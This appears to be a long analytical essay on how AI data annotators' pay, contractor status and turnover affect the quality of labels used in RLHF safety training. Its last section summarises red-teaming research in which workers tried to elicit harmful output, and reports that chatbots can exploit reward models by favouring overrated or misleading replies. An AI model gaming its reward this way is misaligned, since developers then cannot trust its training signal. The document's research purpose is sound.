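*Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, reports the best-known test of whether money improves this kind of work. In one task, people put traffic-camera pictures taken two seconds apart in order, which is hard when the traffic is barely moving. According to The Penn Gazette, the University of Pennsylvania's alumni magazine, the experiment assigned people to one of three pay levels without their knowledge. Those on higher pay sorted more pictures but were no more accurate. In a second task, they looked for words in a jumble of letters.

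The Penn Gazette describes the money as a bonus for accuracy on top of a salary, but Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, describe it as a fixed reward for each completed task. If Yin and colleagues are right, the simple model predicts the result, because people could move on to another task for the same reward.

Mason and Watts also asked workers what the work should have paid. Workers named more than they had received, and those who had been paid more named higher figures. Psychologists call this anchoring: people judge what is fair by the first figure they see. The better-paid workers may therefore not have felt well paid, which would give them another reason not to try harder.

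Rogstadius and colleagues (2011) reached a similar result in *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance in Crowdsourcing Markets*, where MTurk workers counted malaria parasites in images of blood. Higher pay increased the amount of work done but did not make the counts more accurate. Telling workers they were helping a non-profit health organisation rather than a drug company improved accuracy. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, reports an experiment on labelling information from disasters in which higher pay did not always increase the quantity or quality of work, and sometimes made the labels less accurate.

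The main evidence that higher pay does improve work comes from Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*. They paid 1,000 MTurk workers 50 cents each to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words containing 20 inserted spelling mistakes. After accepting the job, some workers learned that they would get an extra dollar however well they did. These workers found an average of 1.3 more mistakes than those who got only the 50 cents. To check whether gratitude for the surprise explained the result, the researchers ran another experiment in which people identified the matching pairs among 20 pairs of pictures. A flat payment of $1.50, announced in advance, again produced better work than 50 cents.

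Ho and colleagues think that workers looked harder when more money was at stake because they wanted to avoid rejection and hadn't been told how many mistakes they needed to find. Workers who were guaranteed payment for finding a single mistake found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those with no guarantee, which fits this explanation. Earlier experiments had used easy tasks or had explained what was expected, which left less room for doubt.

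The experiments' designs may also explain part of the difference. Each worker could do the proofreading task only once, so workers could not use the time saved by hurrying to proofread another article for $1.50. Mason and Watts let people continue to further tasks. The model therefore predicts different results for the two experiments, although nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly. Most annotation is closer to the Mason and Watts design, because a platform usually wants hundreds of labels from each person.

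Changes in pay may matter more than its level. Yin and colleagues gave workers two puzzles in a row, each with five differences to find between two pictures, and offered a bonus of between 4 and 32 cents for finding all five. When the bonus was the same for both puzzles, people did about as well for 4 cents as for 32. When it fell from 32 cents to 4, they found on average 0.76 fewer differences in the second puzzle than people whose bonus stayed at 32. When it rose from 4 cents to 32, they found only 0.30 more than people whose bonus stayed at 4.

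Outlier workers allege that Scale AI moved them to worse-paid projects without notice. If annotators react to pay cuts as the puzzle workers did, a platform that does this may get worse labels than one that paid the lower rate from the start. But the puzzle workers spent only minutes on the task, and the effect might fade over weeks.

A higher flat rate therefore reliably gets annotators to do more work, but only sometimes makes them more careful. Better pay could also improve labels by bringing in more skilled people, since a platform that advertises $40 an hour will attract different applicants from one that advertises $4. Most of these experiments were designed to exclude that effect by assigning pay at random among people who had already turned up.

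### Paying for accuracy or for time

Ho and colleagues also tested bonuses that workers had to earn. Proofreaders who were promised a dollar for finding 75 per cent of the mistakes that other workers found did about as well as those who got the dollar unconditionally. The earned bonus lowered the average cost per worker from $1.50 to 97 cents. A 5-cent bonus had no visible effect, and larger bonuses brought diminishing returns.

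The wording of the target mattered as well. Workers who had to find 25 per cent of the mistakes that others found did much better than workers who had to find five, although others had found 20, so the two targets were the same. The workers given a percentage did not know the total and probably aimed high to be safe. This complicates the case for platforms being open about how they score annotators, because keeping workers unsure of the standard may be a cheap way to make them try harder.

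Bonuses made no clear difference on two tasks, copying out handwriting and transcribing short clips of heavily accented speech. The handwriting was easy, and workers got 95 per cent of words right even without a bonus. The transcripts were only 75 per cent right, so there was much more room for improvement. Ho and colleagues found that workers who spent longer on proofreading or comparing pictures did better, and they call such tasks "effort-responsive". Workers who spent longer on transcription did not do better. A bonus probably won't help a listener who still cannot make out a word after several attempts.

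Mao, Kamar and colleagues tested payment method most directly in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (2013). They had 356 MTurk workers look for planets in graphs of a star's brightness, which dips slightly when a planet passes in front of it. They had added artificial dips to some graphs, so they knew the right answers. They randomly assigned workers to be paid by the graph, by the minute or by the dip marked, and set the rates so that hourly earnings would be similar. Workers could do up to 200 graphs or an hour's work, and pay never depended on accuracy.

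| Payment | Seconds per graph | Hourly earnings | Marked dips that were real | Real dips that workers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.31 cents per graph | 21 | $5.58 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| 1.97 cents per dip marked | 28 | $4.80 | 63.5% | 48.5% |
| 8 cents per minute | 35 | $4.80 | 71.3% | 49.7% |

People on hourly pay took more than 60 per cent longer than those on a piece rate, and they were more accurate on both measures. At 8 cents a minute, each graph cost about 4.6 cents, 40 per cent more than under the piece rate. Hourly workers were also inactive for 15 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for piece-rate workers, even though sessions ended after three minutes without activity.

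Paying annotators for each dip they marked led them to mark more dips, many of them false. Mao and colleagues thought this could happen without annotators being consciously dishonest, because it was often unclear whether a dip was real. Paying red-teamers only when they succeed, as some Outlier projects reportedly did, could likewise encourage them to report borderline answers as model failures.

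The pilot for this experiment also gives a rough check on the model. Workers in the pilot earned 5.57 cents a graph and took 25 seconds on each. When the researchers cut the rate by 41 per cent for the main experiment, the time fell only to 21 seconds. This suggests that the type of payment affected pace more than the amount did, though the comparison is loose because the workers were different people and workers had discussed the pilot excitedly on their forums.

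Guaranteed pay made people less careful in the proofreading experiment because they were still on a piece rate, so they had a reason to hurry and no longer had a reason to be careful. Hourly pay is also guaranteed, but it made people more careful here because it removed the reason to hurry.

Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, studied a common weakness of piece rates, which is that they can pay the same for tasks that take different amounts of work. MTurk workers drew boxes around every face in a photograph, with as many as 14 faces in some photographs. Accuracy fell as the number of faces rose. Neither paying more for crowded photographs nor adding a bonus afterwards improved the boxes. Most of the researchers worked at Amazon, which had an interest in finding methods that did not cost more, but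 also in getting accurate labels. They note that hourly pay does not always remove the pressure to rush, because firms that supply annotators by the hour may set quotas to keep their prices down.

### Instructions, feedback and purpose

Hettiachchi and colleagues did find one method that worked, called visible gold. Workers occasionally got a photograph for which the researchers already had the right answer, and then saw how well they had done. The best version adjusted how often it tested workers and gave warnings and bonuses based on the results. It raised accuracy by 7.5 per cent over work without feedback.

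Clear instructions can help even more. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) asked 307 people from the research platform Prolific whether 100 building entrances were accessible to wheelchair users. Some got a general standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Others got detailed rules, such as that a ramp must have a handrail and a doorstep of up to two centimetres is acceptable. Half of each group could earn a £3 bonus on top of their £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were right.

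The bonus raised accuracy from 78.2 to 80.1 per cent. People with the rules scored 85.6 per cent, compared with 74.9 per cent for those with the general standard. The bonus made a statistically significant difference only for people with the rules, who scored 86.7 per cent when they had it. That makes sense, since a bonus can't improve accuracy if people are trying hard to apply the wrong criterion.

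The comparison favours detailed rules over pay, because Laux and colleagues used those rules to decide the right answers. Someone given only the general standard might reasonably accept a gentle ramp with no handrail and be marked wrong. Some of the 10.7-point gap therefore comes from knowing the researchers' definition rather than from looking more carefully. The pay was also generous, at £4.50 for a task that took under five minutes on average, so the experiment cannot show how a bonus affects someone who is struggling to earn the minimum wage.

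Annotators may also work better if they know what their labels are for. In Chandler and Kapelner (2012), *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, about 2,500 MTurk workers labelled medical images. Some were told they were marking tumour cells to help researchers, some were told nothing about the purpose, and some were told their labels would be discarded. According to *Making Better Use of the Crowd*, workers who knew the purpose did more work than those who were told nothing, but their work was not more accurate. The workers who thought their labels would be discarded were less accurate. Many annotators on commercial projects don't know who the client is or what model they are training. They don't necessarily think the work is useless, but a long run of unexplained tasks could start to feel that way.

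None of these experiments tested the conditions that annotators complain about most, such as disturbing material, empty queues and the fear of deactivation. An annotator who has read accounts of abuse for six hours may well judge material differently in the seventh, but that is a guess, and it applies to employees as much as contractors.

### Why harm ratings are harder to pay for

The tasks in these experiments were proofreading, sorting and comparing pictures, counting parasites, finding planets, drawing boxes around faces and judging doorways. None involved judging the safety of an AI model's answers, and nearly all had a right answer that the researchers knew in advance.

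*Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* points out that the studies in which pay improved quality all used work that researchers could check objectively, which affects what those studies can show about safety work. There is no answer key for whether a chatbot's reply to someone with an eating disorder is mildly or seriously harmful. A client can compare ratings against a written policy or compare annotators with each other, but both methods measure agreement rather than accuracy.

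In the model, *a*(*t*) is the chance that the requester accepts an answer, not the chance that the answer is right. Suppose an annotator thinks a reply is dangerous but expects most others to call it harmless. If the platform scores people by how often they match the majority, the annotator earns more by calling it harmless. Higher pay, or a greater fear of losing the work, would then strengthen the incentive to label against their own judgment. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, argues that this happens and describes insecure data workers who put compliance with the requester ahead of honest judgment to avoid losing money. The review draws this theme from the literature and does not measure how often annotators do it.

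The experiment closest to this kind of judgment is Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu (2016), *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives*, which tested several plain-English explanations of a bonus on workers labelling emotions. One explanation, based on a scheme that rewards people for matching others on less predictable answers, clearly improved the work, but only when the task was difficult. These preliminary results suggest that bonuses can work for subjective labels if the scheme doesn't simply reward people for choosing the most common answer.

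It is also unclear whether annotators rate harm more accurately when they put in more effort. Rereading a long answer could reveal a dangerous instruction near the end. But a second look might only confirm the first impression, and then no payment scheme would help much. A developer could find out by having specialists rate a few hundred answers and checking whether annotators who spent longer on those answers agreed with the specialists more often.

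### Annotators who use AI

An annotator in a hurry can now use a chatbot instead of skimming. Suppose pasting in the harm-rating task and copying out the reply takes five seconds, and requesters accept 95 per cent of the results. At 10 cents a rating, with 10 seconds spent searching for each task, the annotator would earn $22.80 an hour, more than four times what careful work pays. The acceptance rate would have to fall below about 21 per cent before careful work paid better, and raising the piece rate would again not change which method pays more.

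The 2023 Swiss study mentioned earlier, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* by Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, was the first well-known attempt to measure this. The researchers asked 44 MTurk workers to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They estimated that workers had used a language model for 33 to 46 per cent of the summaries, based on software trained to recognise ChatGPT's writing and on keystroke records, which show when someone pastes in text instead of typing it. The sample was small and chatbots are good at summarising, so the figure is not a good estimate for MTurk as a whole.

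Later studies have found comparable rates elsewhere. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30 per cent of workers on a similar summarising task used a language model when nobody mentioned the subject. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero reported that 34 per cent of the people they surveyed on a popular research platform said they had used language models to help answer open-ended questions. The true share could be higher, because people may understate a habit that could get their account closed.

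These figures cover only written answers. The rate of AI use could be quite different for preference comparisons or harm ratings. A rating is a single click, so it leaves no text for detection software to examine. An annotator can also read a chatbot's opinion in another window or on a phone without typing anything suspicious.

AI help can improve a label, since a good model may spot a factual error that a tired person would miss. But a developer who pays for a human judgment and receives a chatbot's may not know it. Some clients now build AI into the task openly, by having people check labels that a model has suggested. Munir and colleagues report that these annotators tend to confirm any plausible suggestion, because disagreeing takes much more thought. Accepting the suggestion is also the quickest way to get paid, so what looks like a psychological bias may partly be a response to the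 piece rate.

The most detailed public account of low-effort work on a contractor platform concerns Scale AI. In June 2025, Inc. magazine reported on internal documents about projects that Scale ran for Google in 2023 and 2024. According to Inc., unqualified contributors flooded the projects with what staff called spam, including gibberish, wrong information and text copied from chatbots, and many of them still got paid because Scale could not catch them all. Scale replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had clear safeguards to detect and remove spam before any data went to customers.

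The two accounts can both be partly true, since a platform can receive a lot of spam and still pass little of it on to the client. The documents described Scale's struggle to control its workforce, and Inc. had no independent measurement of the data Google received. The reports fit the model, in that contributors who could get paid for rubbish had little reason to submit anything else. They are weaker evidence that low wages were the cause, because someone who doesn't intend to do the work will be attracted by $40 an hour at least as much as by $15.

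### What contractor status itself changes

None of these experiments compared contractors with employees. They show that payment method can affect how carefully people work and that the level of pay sometimes does, but any claim about contractor status has to be based on how that status changes the terms in the model.

Some of those changes cancel out. A platform can drop a contractor at once, which raises *p* and ought to make people more careful. But contractors also expect less future work from any one platform, which lowers *T*, and they may see careful colleagues lose their accounts for no apparent reason. Employees usually have more to lose and a better idea of what would get them dismissed, but they can still face strong pressure to hurry, as GlobalLogic's raters did.

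Employment has a clearer advantage under piece rates, because employers must top up earnings that fall below the minimum wage. The careful annotator in the example earns $5.09 an hour and the careless one $10.80. Under the federal minimum, the careful annotator would get $7.25, and the gain from hurrying would shrink from $5.71 an hour to $3.55. If the minimum were $15, both would get $15 and neither would earn more by hurrying.

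The employer would then pay the careful annotator about 30 cents for each accepted label and the careless one about 14 cents. Unless the employer could see that the slower labels were better, it would have good reason to set a quota or dismiss the careful annotator.

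## Why annotators leave, and what is lost when they do

Some annotators quit, and others lose their work because the project ends or the platform closes their account. Contractor status makes these departures cheaper for the companies that buy the labels.

When an employee quits, the employer usually has to pay a replacement to learn the job, whereas contractors often train without pay. When a project ends, an employer must find its staff other work, pay them to wait or lay them off, sometimes with notice and severance. A platform can stop offering contractors tasks, or close their accounts without facing the claims a dismissed employee might bring. According to Mercor's help page, a decision to remove someone from a project is final and support staff cannot overturn it, although the contractor can ask the project lead for background information.

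### Why clients want a workforce they can drop

These savings matter most to a client whose demand is uneven. Suppose a developer needs 1,000 annotators for the three months before it trains a model and 100 for the rest of the year, each working 30 hours a week at $20 an hour. Using contractors and paying only for the hours it needs would cost about $10.1 million. Keeping all 1,000 on the payroll all year would cost $31.2 million. If the developer hired them as employees and laid off 900 with four weeks' pay, it would spend $2.2 million, or 21 per cent, more than with contractors.

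Demand can also move suddenly from one platform to another. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI, and other clients began to leave. OpenAI was one of them, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* quoted Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, as saying his company was already seeing "a huge influx of demand" from Scale's former customers.

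A month after Meta's investment, Scale cut 200 employees and stopped working with 500 contractors. OODA Loop's *Scale AI to Cut 14% of Staff Following Meta Investment* mentions severance only for the employees. Some contractors may have followed the work to Mercor, but they would have had to pass its screening and build a new record there.

### How long MTurk workers stayed

The best measurements of turnover come from MTurk. *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis, 2018) uses capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they mark one catch, release it and see what share of the next catch is marked.

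The researchers used a survey on MTurk that paid 5 cents and took about 30 seconds. They posted it every 15 minutes from March 2015 to July 2017, let each worker answer once every 30 days, and received 84,511 responses from 39,461 people. In April 2015, 2,812 workers answered. Of the 2,828 who answered in June, 593 had also answered in April. If April's respondents made up the same share of the whole workforce, MTurk had 2,812 × 2,828 ÷ 593 workers, or about 13,400.

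That calculation assumes that nobody left between the two months. But samples taken further apart had fewer workers in common, as one would expect if workers were leaving. Difallah and colleagues assumed that a worker's chance of still being on the platform after *t* days was e^(−λ*t*) and estimated the departure rate λ from the shrinking overlap. They found that half of the workers would leave within 404 days, which means about one in seven would leave during a three-month project.

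Many people answered the survey only once, while a few answered almost every month. The simple calculation also assumes that everyone is equally likely to answer, so it makes the workforce look smaller than it is, because the most active workers tend to turn up in both samples and increase the overlap. After allowing for this, Difallah and colleagues estimated that about 178,800 people had been available over the 28 months, but only about 2,450 at any moment. The total is uncertain because it includes a large majority who never answered the survey. Two other methods gave a minimum of 97,579 and a range of 125,000 to 130,000.

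An earlier estimate implied faster turnover. Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015), in *The Average Laboratory Samples a Population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers*, found that half of the workers available to academic laboratories left within about seven months. Difallah and colleagues object that this analysis left out the most active workers and treated the rest as equally likely to take part. They mainly dispute the estimate of 7,300 workers, but the choice of workers could also affect the departure rate.

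CloudResearch's *How Many Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers Are There in 2019?* reports that in each of three years, more than half of the American workers who used its TurkPrime service were new to the platform. Many of them may have tried a few tasks and left, so newcomers probably did much less than half of the work.

Difallah and colleagues do not report the most active people's share of the work, but their fitted distribution implies that the top tenth would have given about 54 per cent of the survey answers. Work on ordinary tasks was probably even more concentrated, because a full-time worker could complete hundreds of them in a day but could answer the survey only once every 30 days. Hara and colleagues' logs were similarly skewed, with the mean time recorded per worker about six times the median. Requesters therefore lose very little from most departures, but they could lose a lot if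 some of the most active workers left.

None of these methods shows why people left. Someone who quit, someone whose account Amazon closed and someone who got bored with 5-cent surveys all disappear from the data in the same way.

### Whether employees stay longer

Sama's employees in Nairobi had an average tenure of 25 months in 2020, according to *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026). On MTurk, half of workers leave within 404 days, which implies an average stay of about 19 months if workers leave at a constant rate. The comparison is rough because an MTurk worker who did one task a month still counted as present. In 2017, Sama said it wanted workers to move on within two years.

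Annotators who leave may still benefit from the experience. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, randomly assigned applicants to training, training plus a referral for a job at Sama, or neither. Vota reports that those with a referral earned 37 per cent more than the comparison group, while training alone brought no gain after two and a half years. People who had worked at Sama and then left also earned more, which suggests that other employers valued the experience. But this comparison was not randomised, and more capable workers may have been more likely to leave.

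### Mercor's Musen project

In November 2025 Mercor ended Musen, a project in which thousands of contractors reviewed short videos from Facebook and Instagram. Forbes (2025) interviewed five of them. They said that the project's Slack group had at one point included more than 5,000 people, and that managers had told them in October to expect work until at least December. Workers were told that the client was Meta, although Mercor did not officially identify it. They then lost access to Slack and learned by email that the project was over.

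Within hours, Mercor offered some of the contractors work on another project, Nova, at $16 an hour, down from $21 on Musen. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that one contractor who moved said the tasks were nearly identical. Another contractor told Forbes, "You don't just dump thousands of people."

Mercor attributed the closure to changes in the project's scope and said Nova would offer "greater earning stability and consistent access to work". Foody said the job descriptions and onboarding materials had made clear that Musen was temporary. Mercor's head of communications called the workers' claims "inaccurate" and declined to comment further.

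Both sides could be right about the project's length, since a temporary project can still end earlier than managers led people to expect. Mercor's point about stability also has some support, because contractors said they had recently faced occasional pauses on Musen and got fewer hours than promised. But a contractor would need 31 per cent more hours on Nova to earn the same amount, or just over 26 paid hours a week for someone who had been getting 20.

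### xAI's in-house annotators

Two months earlier, xAI had dismissed at least 500 of the annotators who trained its chatbot, Grok. Reuters' *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators* (2025) reports that the company notified them of the dismissals by email on a Friday night. They made up about a third of the annotation team, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI lays off 500 employees from data annotation team* (2025).

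These annotators worked directly for xAI, not through a platform or an outsourcing firm. They still lost access to its systems immediately. But Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) reports that xAI promised to pay them until their contracts ended or until 30 November, about 11 weeks later. Nobody has reported a similar payment to the Musen contractors.

xAI described the decision as a change in the kind of annotator it needed. Its email said that it no longer required most generalist "AI tutors", and the company announced that it would increase its team of specialists tenfold, in fields including medicine, finance and safety. That could improve labels that need expert knowledge. But people who had learned how xAI wanted Grok's answers judged left at the same time, and a new doctor or banker would still have to learn that.

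Employees also depend on their employer's survival. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by November 2026, seven months after announcing its Nairobi layoffs, Sama was winding down and selling its assets. A client who wanted to rehire Sama's trained teams would now have to find the workers one by one.

### What happens to the labels

Contractors who join a project often have to learn its guidelines in their own time. If that takes five unpaid hours, a rate of $20 an hour works out to $19.51 over 200 paid hours, but only $17.78 over 40. Annotators therefore have more reason to skim the guidelines when they expect a project to be short.

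The platform also has less reason to train annotators well if it expects to need a different group next month. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, 87 per cent of American data workers said they were regularly assigned tasks they had not been adequately trained for. The survey did not check their labels, so it cannot show how many mistakes resulted.

Successive groups of annotators may also apply the same rules differently. Suppose one group gives a harm score of 2 to any answer that names a dangerous drug dose without recommending it, and the next group gives the same kind of answer a 4. Each group may be consistent, but if they rate different answers, the developer may conclude that the second batch is more harmful.

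Agreement among annotators, the usual check on label quality, would not necessarily catch this. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They argue that agreement does not establish that labels are valid, because annotators can share the same misreading of a rule. Two groups of annotators could each show high internal agreement and still disagree with each other.

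*What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024), a study of paraphrases in news interviews, provides some evidence that groups of annotators differ. The researchers recruited annotators in several rounds on the platform Prolific, and people who joined later passed fewer quality checks during training and took longer. The researchers did not know why, and for later studies they recruited everyone at once. They had discarded annotators who failed the checks, so the finished labels probably suffered little.

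Keeping the same person does not guarantee consistency either. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the role of each one, then did so again months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently the second time. This was one person on an unusually interpretive task, so we can't infer from it how much ratings of harm would change. But it does mean that some of the difference between an old group's labels and a new group's might have appeared even if nobody had left.

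Short projects also give annotators less reason to protect their reputations. In the efficiency-wage example with ratings at 20 cents, careful work pays better when the annotator expects 500 more hours of work, but hurrying pays better once fewer than about 220 hours remain.

### Whether experience and training help

How much is lost when an annotator leaves depends on how much annotators improve with practice. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) followed crowd workers on three datasets of image descriptions and questions about images. Among those who completed more than 100 tasks, accuracy changed very little between their first task and their last. Good workers were good from the start, so a requester who lost one could replace them with an equally good new worker. Harm guidelines can be much longer and harder to apply than instructions for describing a photograph, so practice may help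 more with safety labels.

Long service can also bring fatigue. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracked three annotators who labelled the emotional tone of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh. Runs of five or more became more common for two annotators from the fifth batch onward, and agreement fell most steeply in those batches. The researchers interpret long runs as a sign that people have stopped thinking about each item. The pattern may not hold beyond these three annotators, but it suggests that a break or a new annotator can sometimes help.

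The evidence for training is better, though little of it concerns harmful content. In Laux and colleagues' experiment on wheelchair access, detailed rules raised accuracy much more than a bonus did. For hate speech, Zeerak Waseem's *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016) compared feminist and anti-racism activists with amateur annotators from CrowdFlower. The amateurs were more likely to label a tweet as hate speech. The activists had years of prior knowledge, so the comparison does not show what a few hours of training would do, or whether annotators get better after a month of rating harm.

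### How to measure the cost of turnover

No known study links annotator turnover to label quality, in safety work or any other kind. A platform could run one by having specialists rate a few hundred chatbot answers for harm and mixing those answers unannounced into every group's work. It would record when each annotator joined, how much training they had and which version of the guidelines they used. Some annotators would rate the same answers again months later, to show how much individuals' ratings change when they stay.

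The platform would also need to record why people left. Turnover could improve the labels if the platform mostly closes the accounts of careless annotators, but would worsen them if the best annotators quit for better work. The clearest comparison would come from a project that a client ended for its own commercial reasons, because good and bad annotators would have lost their work together. If the client later restarted the project, the platform could rehire a random half of the old group, fill the other places with newcomers and compare the two groups' ratings on the hidden answers.

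## How annotators' errors reach a model's safety training

Hurried or poorly trained annotators make a model less safe only if their mistakes affect what the model learns. Many don't, because a developer trains on tens of thousands of labels and one person's errors mostly cancel out. Mistakes that many annotators make in the same way are much harder to remove.

### From one comparison to a change in behaviour

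Developers usually turn annotators' comparisons into model behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did this. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get into a neighbour's locked shed. One reply explains how to pick the lock, and another suggests asking the neighbour. An annotator marks the second reply as better, which gives the developer one comparison.

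The developer then trains a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and a reply and produces a single score. Training adjusts the scores until the better reply in each comparison tends to have the higher one. The gap between two scores predicts how often people would choose one reply over the other:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

The prediction is 50 per cent if the two scores are equal and 88 per cent if A scores two points more than B.

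In the last step, the chatbot writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores the replies without anyone having to read them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their comparison data and another 369,000 written by a language model. An annotator's judgment about a locked shed can therefore influence replies about alarms and safes that no annotator saw.

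This last step can also magnify errors in the reward model, because the chatbot is rewarded for any kind of reply the reward model overrates. To test for this, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained chatbots against the first reward model and checked them with the second. The two gave similar scores up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the first scored the chatbots higher than the second did.

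Harm ratings can also affect a chatbot more directly. A developer can use them to train a filter that blocks replies or removes harmful text from training data, as OpenAI did with the labels from Sama's workers in Nairobi. The developer can also have the chatbot write several replies and show only the ones that score as least harmful, without retraining the chatbot.

### Anthropic's annotators in 2022

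Bai and colleagues recruited American MTurk workers who held Amazon's Masters qualification, and hired others through the freelancing site Upwork. About 20 MTurk workers produced roughly 80 per cent of the early data. The researchers reviewed these workers' conversations and kept working with those whose writing was varied and sophisticated. They expected people who wrote well to judge well too, and did not screen anyone on their labels.

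Anthropic's researchers later compared their labels with the workers' on about 320 examples. The two groups agreed only about 63 per cent of the time, against the 50 per cent expected by chance. If the researchers were always right, the workers were right about 63 per cent of the time. If both groups were equally accurate and erred independently, each was right about 75 per cent of the time. Both calculations assume that every comparison has a right answer, but Anthropic had largely let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

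The reward model did better than this level of agreement might suggest, apparently because much of the workers' inconsistency averaged out. The largest version agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. It also scored 86 per cent on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, on which other researchers had reported an average human score of 75 per cent.

Its most confident mistakes on that test were all about honesty. It preferred impressive but misleading answers to replies that admitted ignorance. Researchers had written the test answers by hand, so those answers may have been unlike anything in the training data. But workers also often chose replies with broken web links, and if most workers don't check facts, averaging their choices cannot correct the resulting errors.

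Some problems came from the design of the task. In early trials, workers had to provoke harmful replies while picking the less harmful of two, which confused them and often led to errors. For the main dataset, Anthropic had workers pick the more harmful reply instead, so the data contained few examples of a good response to a harmful request. Some early chatbots recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure, a problem that more careful labelling would not have fixed.

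*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attempts by 324 American workers, 307 of them recruited from MTurk, to get harmful output from Anthropic's models. At each turn the worker chose the more harmful of two replies, and at the end rated the attempt's success from 0 to 4. About 50 workers made 80 per cent of the attempts.

MTurk workers received $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. Ganguli and colleagues found that workers could finish at least two sets an hour, which comes to $15 to $19 an hour and at least matched California's minimum wage at the time. This estimate excludes time spent searching for tasks. Upwork workers received $20 an hour.

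Three reviewers then reread a sample of 1,000 attempts and rated how successful each had been. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

People rating the same red-team conversation often disagreed about whether the model had done anything bad. Kappa measures agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On a choice between two equally common answers, 63 per cent agreement gives a kappa of 0.26. For the red-team ratings, kappa was 0.32 when the calculation included the person who had made the attempt. It rose to 0.55 when the researchers left that person out and reduced the scale to success or failure.

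Ganguli and colleagues took more care of their workers than most of the companies described earlier. They warned workers about the content and let red-teamers choose their own topics. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it, could message the researchers on Slack, and were paid by the hour because moderation experts had said that quotas add to stress. In 49 survey responses from 15 reviewers, the average rating for feeling upset was 0.31 out of 4. The survey was voluntary, and people who hoped for more work had a reason to play down any distress, but the scores are very low.

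Some workers still produced poor data. They reused a template that asked for an insulting term for a given group starting with a given letter, changing only the group and the letter. Ganguli and colleagues link this to MTurk's pay per task. Bai and colleagues found it easier to get very high-quality work on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, although MTurk workers were much faster. Neither observation isolates the effect of pay, because the two sites also had different workers.

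The labels changed how the models behaved. Ganguli and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF became harder to red-team as they grew larger, while models without safety training did not. But the harm scores behind this finding came from a reward model trained on the red-teamers' own choices. When they used the red-teamers' ratings of their own success instead, they found no clear trend with size.

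### How voting offsets individual mistakes

A developer can buy several labels for each item and keep the most common one. Suppose each annotator is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. In a group of three, all are right 51.2 per cent of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4 per cent of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. With five annotators, that rises to 94.2 per cent.

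One annotator who is right 90 per cent of the time is therefore worth about three at 80 per cent. If the less accurate annotators cost 10 cents a label, a developer could pay the more accurate one nearly 30 cents and be no worse off. This makes a business case for higher pay only where higher pay improves accuracy, which it did in some pay experiments but not others.

Developers often don't have several annotators vote on each pair of replies. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, notes that the standard approach treats annotators as interchangeable and needs only one label per pair. Training the reward model then averages across these labels. If most comparisons mark instructions for burglary as the worse reply, the reward model will usually learn that pattern even if some labels mark them as the better one.

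### Errors that voting does not remove

Voting works because independent annotators make different mistakes. But suppose the guidelines are unclear about fictional violence, and every annotator misreads them in the same way on 10 per cent of items. If each annotator is right 80 per cent of the time overall, extra votes cannot raise accuracy above 90 per cent.

| Situation | One annotator right | Majority of three right | Majority of five right |
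|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
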